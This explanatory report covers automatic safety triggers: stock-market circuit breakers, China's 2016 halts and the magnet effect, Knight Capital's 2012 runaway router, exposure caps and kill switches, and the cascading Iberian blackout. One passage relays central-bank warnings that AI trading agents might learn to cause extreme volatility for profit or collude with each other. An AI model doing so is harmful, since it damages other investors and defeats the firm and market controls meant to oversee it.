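| Date | Fall at the key moment | Market-wide halt? | Were buyers scarce? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October 1997 | 4.5% | Yes | Little evidence of it |
| 6 May 2010 | About 9% | No | Yes, some shares traded at one cent |
| 18 March 2020 | 7% | Yes | Probably not before the halt |

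The last entry is based on the number of shares available at the best quoted prices. In the minutes before the halt on 18 March, that number was close to its January level for most groups of stocks. It was low before the other three halts, but those mornings are harder to interpret because many stocks had not yet opened for trading.

A price index still has practical advantages as a trigger because it is public and updated every second, and traders know in advance what level will cause a halt. The MWCB Working Group considered using a heavily traded fund or future instead, but rejected the idea because a temporary shortage of buyers in that one product could stop the whole market. An error in calculating the index could also cause a false halt or prevent a required one, so the group recommended that a separate organisation calculate the S&P 500 independently as a backup.

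The single-share rule comes closer to measuring the problem directly. When a share's price reaches a band, the rule starts a 15-second test of whether anyone will buy at that price, and trading pauses only if the test fails. COMPOSER-LLM, the sepsis system described earlier, similarly uses a middling risk score to start a closer check before it sends an alert. In both cases, a simple measurement triggers a more relevant one, which determines the response. A market-wide version would be harder to build because it would have to combine thousands of order books within seconds, but the readings taken before the 18 March halt suggest that it could sometimes reach a different decision.

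### Recent halts and overnight trading

In April 2025, new US tariffs caused stock markets to fall steeply around the world. The S&P 500 lost about 6% on 4 April, too little to trigger a halt. On the next trading day, 7 April, circuit breakers briefly suspended trading in index futures in Japan, and South Korea's exchange blocked automated sell orders for five minutes. The Korean rule is narrower than the American one because it lets other investors continue to sell.

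Longer trading hours now pose a bigger challenge to the US rules. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reported that several exchanges would start overnight sessions, from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., on 6 December 2026. Together with their existing sessions, this would keep them open 23 hours a day, five days a week. Overnight trading through brokerages and banks made up only 0.8% of all share trading in the second quarter of 2026. With so few buyers and sellers, a single large order can move a price sharply.

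The ordinary price bands apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. In *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the SEC approved temporary bands for overnight trading. They are based on the official close and the last sale as of 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20% below the lower of the two prices, and the upper band is 20% above the higher. If those prices are $40 and $42, the overnight bands are $32 and $50.40, compared with $38 and $42 in the daytime example. For shares that close at $1 or more, each band must also be at least $3 from its reference price. If both prices are $5, the share can therefore trade between $2 and $8, a move of 60% in either direction.

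These bands limit prices but stay fixed overnight, and reaching one does not automatically pause trading as it can by day. The listing exchange can choose to halt a share, for example if orders keep arriving outside the bands, but the share then stays closed for the rest of the overnight session. Keeping it closed is sensible, since a reopening auction at 2 a.m. might attract almost nobody. However, staff must decide whether to halt the share at an hour when fewer of them are likely to be watching.

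The exchanges accept that fixed bands may sometimes keep a price from reflecting real news. In Nasdaq's *Twenty-Seventh Amendment of the Plan to Address Extraordinary Market Volatility* (2026), they argue that protection against trades at freak prices justifies this drawback, and that the bands would materially affect only a minority of shares. The bands end at 4 a.m., and none apply for the five and a half hours before the opening, because companies often publish results then and the exchanges want prices to respond freely.

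The market-wide halt does not apply at night or in the early morning either. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, a position paper from the trading firm Optiver, calls for coordinated rules in these hours so that share and futures prices do not diverge. The concern is reasonable, because index futures cannot fall more than 7% overnight under limits that the CME adopted in October 2020, while individual shares can now fall 20% or more. After very bad news, futures could be stuck at their limit while shares continued to fall, and traders would lose one of their main guides to the value of the whole market.

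The exchanges plan to collect data on overnight trading and then propose permanent rules, which they expect will include moving bands like those used during the day.

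## China's market-wide halts of January 2016

China introduced a rule for market-wide trading halts on 1 January 2016. The regulator suspended the rule after it closed the stock market early on two of the next four trading days. Many observers concluded that the rule had worsened the falls it was meant to contain.

China adopted market-wide halts in response to a crash in which the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, lost 45% between June and August 2015. In September, the China Securities Regulatory Commission asked for public comments on a proposed halt, and it announced the final rule on 4 December, according to Jian, Zhu and colleagues in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. If the index moved 5% in either direction from the previous close, trading in shares and index futures would pause for 15 minutes,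 and if it moved 7%, the market would close for the rest of the day.

### The two days

The first trading day under the rule was Monday 4 January. Prices fell from the opening, after economic data described as weak in *China stocks tank, triggers circuit breaker* (Sweeney and Shen, 2016). Investors also knew that a ban on share sales by major shareholders was about to expire. The index reached the 5% threshold 12 minutes after the lunch break.

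| | Monday 4 January | Thursday 7 January |
|---|---|---|
| Trading opens | 9:30 a.m. | 9:30 a.m. |
| Index down 5%, trading pauses | 1:12 p.m. | 9:42 a.m. |
| Trading resumes | about 1:27 p.m. | about 9:57 a.m. |
| Index down 7%, market closes | 1:33 p.m. | 9:58 a.m. |
| Trading time lost to the closure | about 1½ hours | about 3½ hours |

According to Astro Awani's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets*, turnover surged when trading resumed on Monday and peaked in the last minute before the market closed. Shares in CRRC, China's biggest trainmaker, lost 8.1% over the day, including a drop of 2.8% in the final seven minutes. Investors feared they would be unable to sell after the second halt.

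On Thursday, the market took about a minute to fall from the first threshold to the second. It traded for only 14 minutes that day, according to Quartz's *It took only 14 trading minutes to break China’s stock market today*. The regulator suspended the rule late that evening. By then, Shanghai had fallen 12% and Shenzhen 15% since the end of December, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland.

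### Two thresholds close together

Suppose the index closed at 100 the day before. The Chinese rule paused trading at 95 and closed the market for the day at 93, so a further fall of 2.1% after trading resumed was enough to close it. Under the current US rule, the index would have to fall a further 14% after the first pause, from 93 to 80, before the market closed for the day, with another short halt in between.

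The 15-minute pause only briefly delayed anyone who wanted to sell, but a closure forced them to hold their shares until at least the next morning, whatever news arrived overnight. Anyone who still wanted to sell when trading resumed after the pause therefore had a good reason to do it immediately.

The United States had already used thresholds with almost the same spacing. Its two halts in October 1997 came at falls of about 4.5% and 7.2%. The MWCB Working Group reports a belief that the low thresholds, the short distance between them and the prospect of an early close may have added to the selling after the first halt. In 1998, the exchanges moved the thresholds much further apart.

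A 5% threshold was also low for such a volatile market. The CSI 300 fell by more than 5% on both 19 and 26 June 2015. By contrast, the MWCB Working Group counted only 16 days between 1962 and early 2021 on which the S&P 500 fell 7% or more below its previous close.

### Why a halt can attract the price

In a magnet effect, a halt threshold draws the price towards it. Jian and colleagues trace the idea to a 1994 paper by the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam. Traders who need to sell usually spread their orders over time. If a halt seems close, they sell sooner, even at a worse price, to be sure of selling at all. Their orders push the price down, which makes the halt more likely.

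Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, show how this can happen even if nobody panics and everyone has the same information. In their model, optimists and pessimists disagree about how fast the value of a share will grow, and the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares. While the market is open, the optimists can keep their debt under control by selling some shares whenever the price falls. Once the market closes they can't, and bad news could leave them unable to repay. They therefore have to clear their debts before the closure by selling shares to the pessimists, so the price must fall to whatever the pessimists are willing to pay.

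In a simplified example with invented numbers, optimists hold 90% of the wealth and value a share at 100, while pessimists value it at 98. Without a halt, the price is roughly the average of the two valuations, weighted by wealth, or 99.8. Now suppose the market will close if the price falls to 95, and bad news lowers both valuations equally.

| Loss of value from bad news | Optimists' valuation | Pessimists' valuation | Price without a halt rule | Price with a halt rule |
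|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97 | 95 | 96.8 | 95 (market closes) |
| 4.8 | 95.2 | 93.2 | 95 | Market already closed |

With the rule, bad news worth 3 points closes the market, although the price would otherwise not reach 95 until the bad news was worth 4.8 points. The rule also makes the price more volatile near the threshold, because a 3-point loss in value causes the price to fall by almost 5 points.

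Chen and colleagues assume a threshold of 5%, daily volatility of 3% in the share's underlying value, and a daily gap of 2 percentage points between the two groups' growth forecasts. In their calculation, price volatility at the threshold reaches 6% a quarter of the way through the day, about twice what it would be without the rule. It reaches only 4.5% three-quarters of the way through, because a halt would lock investors in for less time.

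The increase in volatility is larger when pessimists hold less of the wealth, because they then have little influence on the price until the market is about to close, when their valuation determines it. In the example above, if wealth were split evenly, the price without a halt would be 96 after the 3-point loss, and the rule would lower it by 1 point instead of 1.8.

### What the model assumes

After a halt, the model's market stays closed for the rest of the day, so it represents China's 7% rule better than it represents the 15-minute pause. Investors in the model know each other's beliefs, can trade at every instant while the market is open, and never default. The market has no flaws for a halt to correct. The model can therefore show how a halt harms investors, but not whether the benefits outweigh that harm.

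Those benefits might include giving news time to spread or interrupting a run, in which people sell because they expect others to sell. In *Circuit breakers and market runs*, Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024) describe halts as regulators' standard tool against runs, but also as "ill-understood and understudied".

The results also depend on how far the share's value can move during a closure. In the main model, it can fall by any amount, however short the closure, so optimists cannot safely keep any debt. Chen and colleagues also tried a version that limited the movement. In that version, the halt still lowered prices and raised volatility when optimists started with 30% or 60% of the wealth, but it raised prices and reduced volatility when they started with 90%, as in the main calculation. The 6% figure is therefore best read as an illustration of the mechanism, not an estimate for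 a real market.

### Evidence from the Chinese halts

Jian and colleagues looked for a magnet effect in the prices of Chinese index futures. They divided the four days the rule was in force into one-minute intervals and excluded trading after the first halt on both 4 and 7 January, leaving 624 intervals. They then tested whether prices behaved differently as the index approached the 5% threshold.

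As the index approached the threshold, the price became no more likely to fall in the next minute, and ordinary volatility did not rise significantly. Even very close to the threshold, the price fell in only about half of the intervals. Sudden jumps, however, became more common. In futures on the CSI 300, the average chance of a jump in any minute was 1.6%, and this chance rose by about 1.2 percentage points for each percentage point the index moved closer to the threshold. More contracts also changed hands near the threshold, while the number on offer at the best prices stayed about the same. This suggests that traders were hurrying to sell, not that buyers had withdrawn.

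The result is based on ten jumps and two approaches to the threshold. It was also significant for futures on one of the other two indexes studied, but for futures on the remaining index it was significant only if upward jumps were excluded and weaker evidence was accepted.

As a check, they repeated the test on five trading days in June 2015, when the index fell just as steeply but no halt rule existed. Closeness to an imaginary 5% threshold had no significant effect on jumps. This is the best evidence that the rule itself mattered, but it is not conclusive. The estimated effect in June had the same sign and was a little under half as large, so jumps may become more common in any steep fall.

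Jian and colleagues also say that no major economic news arrived during the rule's four days, which is hard to reconcile with press reports from 4 January. The weak data and the coming end of the ban on share sales probably explain some of the selling. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) later concluded, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, that the halts delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility.

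### Evidence from other markets

Market-wide halts are so rare that most research concerns limits on the price of a single stock or future, and the results conflict. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reviews a study of 439 Taiwanese stocks in 2000 that found a magnet effect at both upper and lower limits, and another that found one in South Korea. It also cites research showing that US Treasury bond futures prices tended to reverse near the limit. Jian and colleagues cite a study of Japanese index futures that found no magnet effect. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports that limits on single stocks calmed trading in China.

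These limits are an imperfect comparison because each one restricts the price of a single stock. An investor who cannot sell one stock may still be able to raise money by selling another, but not when the whole market is closed.

The largest body of data on market-wide halts comes from the United States. In the final version of their paper, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) tested the model on US data, using S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. As the market approached a threshold, volatility and trading volume rose, and sharp falls became more likely. Volatility rose faster close to the threshold. These results fit the model, but some of them would probably occur in a steep fall even without a halt rule.

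The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy reached the opposite conclusion to the MWCB Working Group about the US halts of March 2020. It thought that prices had accelerated towards the 7% threshold and that there was a magnet effect. But three of the four halts came too soon after the opening to show whether there was one.

Taken together, the evidence suggests that traders sometimes rush to sell before a halt, but not that every threshold has this effect.

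### Whether the spacing was to blame

Defenders of trading halts can reply that China chose bad thresholds, and that its experience is weak evidence about halts in general. At the time, Quartz blamed the combination of 5% and 7% thresholds. Hui Chen, one of the model's creators, told Vereckey that a more volatile market needs wider thresholds, so China's should have been wider than the American ones, but they were narrower.

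March 2020 supports this reply. On all four days, the S&P 500 fell further after the first halt but never reached the second threshold, 13%. If the American rule had closed the market at 9%, trading would have ended early on at least three of those days.

The reply is convincing about the second halt on each day, when a small further fall was enough to close the market. It is less convincing about the first halt on 7 January, which came 12 minutes after the opening. Investors who remembered Monday's closure may have sold early to avoid another, or may have been reacting to news. With only two days to study, nobody can tell these explanations apart.

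Blaming the narrow gap between the thresholds also does not refute the magnet effect, because traders have most to gain from selling first when the thresholds are close together and the closure is long. Widening the thresholds reduces how often traders face that choice, and shortening the closure reduces what they lose by waiting.

### When people know the trigger

People can change their behaviour when they know a trigger will affect them, which makes past data a poor guide to setting the trigger. The 5% falls in the index that Chinese regulators could count before 2016 had happened when nobody feared a halt. Chen and colleagues warn that such data can lead regulators to underestimate how often a new rule will stop trading, especially when the threshold is tight.

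The problem arises only when people know about the trigger, can act before it trips and expect to lose something when it does. The cut-off in a sepsis model does not affect a patient's heart rate, but a patient who wants a prescription renewed might not mention a side effect after learning that doing so sends the request to a doctor. Testing the software on old records would not reveal this, because those patients had no such reason to stay silent. Deliberate manipulation of triggers, covered in a later section, is a more serious form of the same problem, but the Chinese halts required only that investors want to sell before the market closed, not that they have any bad intent.

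## Knight Capital and the limits on a firm's own trading software

Exchange halts act on prices, after orders have reached the market. A firm can also limit its own software to stop bad orders before they leave the firm. Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, had several such limits on 1 August 2012. None stopped a faulty program that sent unwanted orders for about 45 minutes and cost Knight more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the SEC's case against the firm, describes what happened that morning.

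### One server out of eight

Knight's order router, SMARS, split each large "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was about to start a program for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new SMARS code to take part. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. The new code also reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on.

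Reusing the flag was safe only if Power Peg was gone from every server. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No one else checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

Power Peg had once limited itself by counting the shares traded for each parent order and stopping when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this count to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. When flagged orders reached the eighth server on 1 August, the old code therefore kept sending child orders indefinitely. Another part of Knight's system registered that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS.

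SMARS turned 212 parent orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 19,000 trades per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it had sold short about $3.15 billion of others, which it would have to buy back. In 75 of the stocks, its trades made up more than a fifth of the volume and helped move the price by more than 5%, so other investors traded at distorted prices too.

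Knight had no procedure for such an incident. Its technicians looked for the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the market, and at one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders reaching those servers then started Power Peg as well.

### Where an automatic limit could have acted

| Point | What Knight had | Why the orders continued |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | One technician's work | Nothing compared the eight servers |
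| Before the market opened | 97 automatic emails reporting "Power Peg disabled" | They were not alerts, and staff generally didn't read them |
| Inside Power Peg | A count of shares traded | Knight had moved it in 2005 |
| Orders leaving SMARS | A cap on how far an order's price could be from the best quote | It did not cover orders received before the opening, such as these 212 |
| The account receiving the surplus trades | A $2 million limit on positions | It had no connection to the software sending orders |
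| The whole firm | A screen showing positions | It could not block orders and raised no alarms |

The 97 emails began at about 8:01 a.m., nearly an hour and a half before the market opened. They concerned a separate batch of orders for early trading, but the same installation error caused them. Someone should have investigated so many messages about a function retired nine years earlier, even though the words "Power Peg disabled" may not have sounded alarming. A rule that kept SMARS disconnected until someone explained the error would have prevented the episode.

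SMARS also lacked a check that compared the orders going in with the orders coming out. Such a check would not have required any information about Power Peg. If a customer asks for 1,000 shares and the router has already bought 1,000, any further purchase for that customer is a mistake.

The $2 million limit came closest to being the right safeguard. It applied to the "33 Account", which held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled order. The surplus trades went there, and senior staff saw the account growing when the market opened. But the account held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones had come from. The monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy, and it didn't display the limits, so anyone watching had to know them already. Knight did have automatic shutdowns elsewhere, which stopped certain strategies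 in one of its trading groups when their losses exceeded a limit.

### The rule that already applied

The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers use their connection. An AI agent trading through a customer's account would therefore also face the broker's limits.

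A broker must have controls that block orders exceeding a preset credit or capital limit, both for each customer and for the broker as a whole. If a customer with a $5 million limit holds $3 million of shares and has $1.5 million of purchases waiting to trade, the software should reject a further order for $1 million, because it would bring the total to $5.5 million. Software that counted only completed trades would add the new order to the $3 million of shares, get $4 million, and accept it. Knight's position limits for some of its trading groups left out waiting orders in this way.

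The broker must also block orders that are probably mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier orders. A price check would catch an offer of $400 for a $40 share, and a size check would catch an order for a million shares from someone who meant a thousand. Neither check would necessarily have caught Knight's fault. The firm's 4 million trades covered about 397 million shares, or roughly 100 shares each, an ordinary size. The danger came from repetition, which the rule addresses by requiring checks over short periods as well as on single orders.

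Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls before the deadline and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, a method that could not reveal a missing control. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the SEC's first under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

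### Kill switches and the European rules

A kill switch lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its orders that have not yet traded. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires one at every investment firm that trades by algorithm. The firm must write a policy on when to use it. The regulation does not restrict its use to a particular post, but compliance staff must either have direct access to it or be able to reach someone who does at all times. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, so that it can stop one faulty program without stopping everything.

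According to ESMA (2017), the EU's securities regulator, firms must be able to withdraw any or all of their orders, but they do not need a single button that cancels every order in every kind of asset. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to set rules for their members' kill switches and for suspending a member's access.

Cancelling orders would not have been enough at Knight, because Power Peg would have sent more. Somebody also had to shut down the router, and the firm would still have held the positions it had built up by then. If those positions grew at a steady rate, they reached about $740 million in the first five minutes, so even a quick human decision would have left Knight with large positions it did not want. The European regulation requires firms to plan for the positions left over after a shutdown.

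It also requires a "throttle" that automatically disables the trading system after a preset number of repeated executions and keeps it off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. If the limit had been, for example, 1,000 trades per parent order, Knight's 212 orders could have produced at most 212,000 trades instead of 4 million.

Other European requirements address Knight's weaknesses more directly than the American rule does. A firm must count an order towards its limits as soon as it sends it. Alerts must appear within five seconds, and both the trader and an independent risk team must monitor the activity. Each year the firm must test its systems at twice the heaviest traffic of the previous six months. A person designated by senior management must review any material change to the software, but because this review takes place before installation, it might not have revealed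 a missed server.

The American rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed" and leaves more of the details to the broker. The European list is easier to audit, but firms still choose most of the numbers. A firm could install every required control and set the thresholds so high that the controls never trip. In exceptional circumstances, a firm may also override a block on a specific trade if its risk team verifies the order and a designated person authorises it.

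### What a cap on exposure can and cannot catch

Power Peg had no measure of its own confidence, so a trigger based on uncertainty would have had nothing to read. A cap on exposure needs only addition. Before each order leaves, the software checks that

existing positions + orders waiting to trade + new order ≤ cap.

Purchases and short sales both count as positive amounts, so they cannot cancel each other out. The check works the same way whether the order comes from a good strategy, a forgotten function or a language model. In terms of Chow's rule, it limits L, the cost of an error, without estimating p, the chance of one.

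Knight's loss was about 7% of the roughly $6.65 billion in positions it built up. The table is based on the assumptions that those positions grew evenly and that any smaller position would have lost the same share of its value. It leaves out Knight's ordinary trading.

| Cap on unwanted positions | Time to reach it | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Under 1 second | $140,000 |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
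| $500 million | 3 minutes 23 seconds | $35 million |
| None | About 45 minutes (staff stopped it) | $460 million |

A firm of Knight's size could not have operated under a $2 million cap on all its trading, because the cap would have tripped constantly. A limit that low suited only an account that should have been nearly empty. Separate caps on small parts of a firm can therefore be much tighter than one cap on the whole. But they depend on accurate figures, and delays on Knight's monitoring screen made its reports inaccurate on the day of the failure.

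A trading program can lose a lot of money without ever holding a large position. If it buys 1,000 shares at $40.02 and immediately sells them at $40, it loses $20 and ends with no shares. If it does this 1,000 times a minute, it loses $1.2 million an hour, while its exposure never exceeds about $40,000. Catching this requires a limit on losses or on the number of trades.

A cap also does not check whether the program is using the right information. In October 2011 a Knight trading desk left test data running after a weekend exercise and used it to quote prices on Monday morning, losing nearly $7.5 million. Knight tightened the controls on that system but did not ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders or rely on stale data. A cap would limit the losses from such a mistake, but checking the age of the data could prevent it.

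### Many firms, each within its limits

Each firm's cap limits only that firm's trading. Suppose 20 firms each trade their full limit of $200 million, and each is equally likely to buy or sell. If they decide independently, most purchases and sales offset each other, leaving a typical imbalance of about $900 million. If all 20 follow the same model and sell, the market has to absorb $4 billion of sales, even though every firm has stayed within its cap.

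Central banks have focused on this possibility. In April 2025 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned that more advanced AI trading could lead firms to take similar positions and react alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reported that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, made a similar point in November 2026 about traders who use a few models trained on overlapping data. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank of England also judges that harm could arise even if every system pursued its intended objective.

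Trading models might also exploit markets deliberately. News Sniffer's *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit*, an archived news article, describes the Bank's concern that models might learn that extreme volatility benefits the firms they serve, and then help to cause it. An exposure cap would limit how hard one such model could push prices, but it would not detect the strategy or stop several agents from colluding. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, raised the risk of collusion in November 2026, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026).

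These are warnings about what could happen, and AI agents still have limited authority in finance. In a survey of financial services that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026, 80% of the firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions under human control. According to Business Quarter, 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, and only 2% had broadly autonomous agents. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in June that firms mostly used autonomous AI in trading for lower-risk tasks such as research.

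Official views of the existing rules have nevertheless shifted. In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By April 2026 the same committee had accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach, and the Bank pointed to tests of herding among AI agents in its defence (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). In June, Breeden said in *Agents of change* (2026) that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that human approval of every action was unlikely to be realistic. Phoebe Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, called this a potential change of approach after years of the Bank insisting that existing frameworks were sufficient.

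The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) went further in November, noting that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them. Knight's history supports only part of the case for new rules. The controls Knight lacked would work on an AI agent's orders as well as on Power Peg's, and the law already required many of them. The stronger argument for new rules is that those controls don't measure what happens between firms.

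The Bank is studying that in Project Logos, a collaboration with the Bank for International Settlements in which AI agents manage portfolios in a simulated market. Breeden wants such work to explore whether agents' objectives could include the public interest, and whether markets need something like a kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a collapse. To stop only AI agents, exchanges would need to know which orders came from them, and perhaps which model each agent used. If agents were placing many of the bids by then, stopping them would also remove buyers just when the market was short of them.

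## Grid equipment that disconnects itself

Most equipment on an electricity grid protects itself by disconnecting when the frequency or voltage leaves a set range. Each disconnection changes the frequency and voltage for everything still connected, which can trigger more disconnections. On 28 April 2025, a chain of such disconnections blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal in about 90 seconds. Markets have a similar problem, since trading firms can each stay within their own limits and still overwhelm a market when they all sell at once.

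### Frequency and voltage

The generators in conventional power stations all spin in step, and their speed sets the grid's frequency, which is normally 50 cycles per second (50 hertz, or Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. If people use more power than the stations produce, the difference comes out of the energy stored in the spinning machines, and they slow down. Before any control responds, the frequency falls at a rate of

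shortfall × normal frequency / (2 × stored energy).

Rouco (2026), in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*, estimates that Spain's machines stored about 57,000 megawatt-seconds of energy shortly before the blackout. If Spain's grid had been isolated and suddenly lost 2,000 megawatts (MW) of generation, its frequency would initially have fallen by about 0.9 Hz per second. Normally, the connection to France spreads such a loss across machines all over Europe, so the frequency falls far more slowly.

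Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current, varies from place to place. It depends largely on *reactive power*, energy that moves back and forth between equipment and the grid in every cycle without doing useful work. Motors and coils absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage nearby, and capacitors produce it, which raises the voltage. Transmission lines do both, absorbing more than they produce when heavily loaded and producing more than they absorb when lightly loaded (Bialek, 2026, *Iberian blackout*). Voltage therefore tends to rise when lines carry less power.

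High voltage can break down insulation and destroy electronics, and running at the wrong frequency can damage turbines. Owners therefore install relays that disconnect their equipment when voltage or frequency moves too far from normal. The rest of the grid is the fallback and has to make up for whatever the equipment was doing.

### Cutting off customers in steps

When the frequency keeps falling, relays at substations disconnect some customers to preserve the supply to the others, which is called load shedding. The relays do this in steps, disconnecting a block of customers as the frequency passes each of a series of thresholds. Great Britain's Grid Code lists nine such steps for England and Wales.

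| Frequency | Demand cut off at this step | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 48.8 Hz | 5% | 5% |
| 48.75 Hz | 5% | 10% |
| 48.7 Hz | 10% | 20% |
| 48.6 Hz | 7.5% | 27.5% |
| 48.5 Hz | 7.5% | 35% |
| 48.4 Hz | 7.5% | 42.5% |
| 48.2 Hz | 7.5% | 50% |
| 48.0 Hz | 5% | 55% |
| 47.8 Hz | 5% | 60% |

Disconnecting demand in small steps limits how many people lose power and reduces the risk of cutting too much, which would send the frequency too high. Britain needed only the first step in August 2019. According to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, the incident cut off more than a million customers for nearly an hour.

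Load shedding has become less dependable. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), a technical note from a US research institute, describes a five-year trend of schemes around the world removing less demand than planned. Rooftop solar is one reason, because disconnecting a street full of solar panels at midday removes generation as well as demand and may make the shortfall worse.

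### The half-hour before the Iberian blackout

ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate the blackout. The panel published its final report in March 2026.

The trouble began with oscillations, in which power surges back and forth between parts of a grid. The first lasted from 12:03 to 12:08 p.m. and repeated about every 1.6 seconds. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, traced it to a solar plant in the province of Badajoz and suspected a fault in the plant's controls (*Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025*, 2025). In the second, from 12:19 to 12:22, generators in Spain and Portugal swung against those in eastern Europe about once every five seconds.

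Red Eléctrica calmed the oscillations by reconnecting transmission lines and reducing exports to France and Portugal, but this left more lines carrying less power each, which raised the voltage. The oscillations had also pulled the voltage down to 375 kilovolts (kV) in places on a network designed for 400, so operators had switched off some shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. When the voltage later rose, they needed the reactors back, and in Spain staff switch them by hand. At 12:32, only about 58% of the country's reactor capacity was connected, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a press briefing on the findings.

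Operators also asked for another gas-fired station in the south, which could have adjusted the voltage continuously but needed an hour and a half to start.

EPRI counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning. In one ten-minute period, operators switched off 17 reactors and switched on five lines. Software that checks whether a grid can survive the next fault typically runs every five to fifteen minutes, so changes that fast can make its latest results obsolete. Iberdrola and Endesa, two power companies in dispute with Red Eléctrica over the causes, paid for EPRI's work and also commissioned Rouco's study.

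### The last 90 seconds

Spanish rules at the time required most wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) calculates that at a typical setting (a power factor of 0.98), a plant absorbs about 0.2 units of reactive power for each unit of useful power. So when such plants cut their output by 500 MW, they also stop absorbing about 100 megavars of reactive power, and the voltage rises.

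That happened just after 12:32, when large renewable plants reduced their output by about that much. The table is based on ENTSO-E's briefing and two accounts of the final report, Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and an article by the trade publication Digital Substation.

| Time | What happened | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output; smaller ones reduce output or disconnect | About 700 MW |
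| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking wind and solar plants with it | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants disconnect in five provinces | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with Europe; load shedding starts | |
| 12:33:21 | The ordinary lines to France disconnect | |
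| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects | |
| 12:33:29 | The blackout is complete | |

The three large disconnections removed 2,010 MW. Rouco notes that Spain's rules require its grid to withstand the sudden loss of 3,000 MW, so the lost power alone should not have caused a collapse. Losing the plants' absorption of reactive power did more damage. The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 megavars, more absorption than the grid had lost during the previous minute's 500 MW reduction. When they disconnected, the voltage rose at neighbouring plants, whose relays then disconnected them too.

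A hypothetical example shows how such a chain can start or stop. Five solar plants have relays set to disconnect them at different voltages, and the voltage has just reached 425 kV.

| Plant | Disconnects at | Voltage afterwards if each loss adds 4 kV | Voltage afterwards if each loss adds 2 kV |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 425 kV | 429 kV | 427 kV |
| B | 428 kV | 433 kV | Stays connected |
| C | 431 kV | 437 kV | Stays connected |
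| D | 434 kV | 441 kV | Stays connected |
| E | 437 kV | 445 kV | Stays connected |

Each relay works as its owner intended, whether the grid loses one plant or five. The number lost depends on how much the voltage rises after each loss, which no single owner controls. Something similar happened in August 2015, when trading in hundreds of funds paused at once and traders lost the prices they needed to value the rest.

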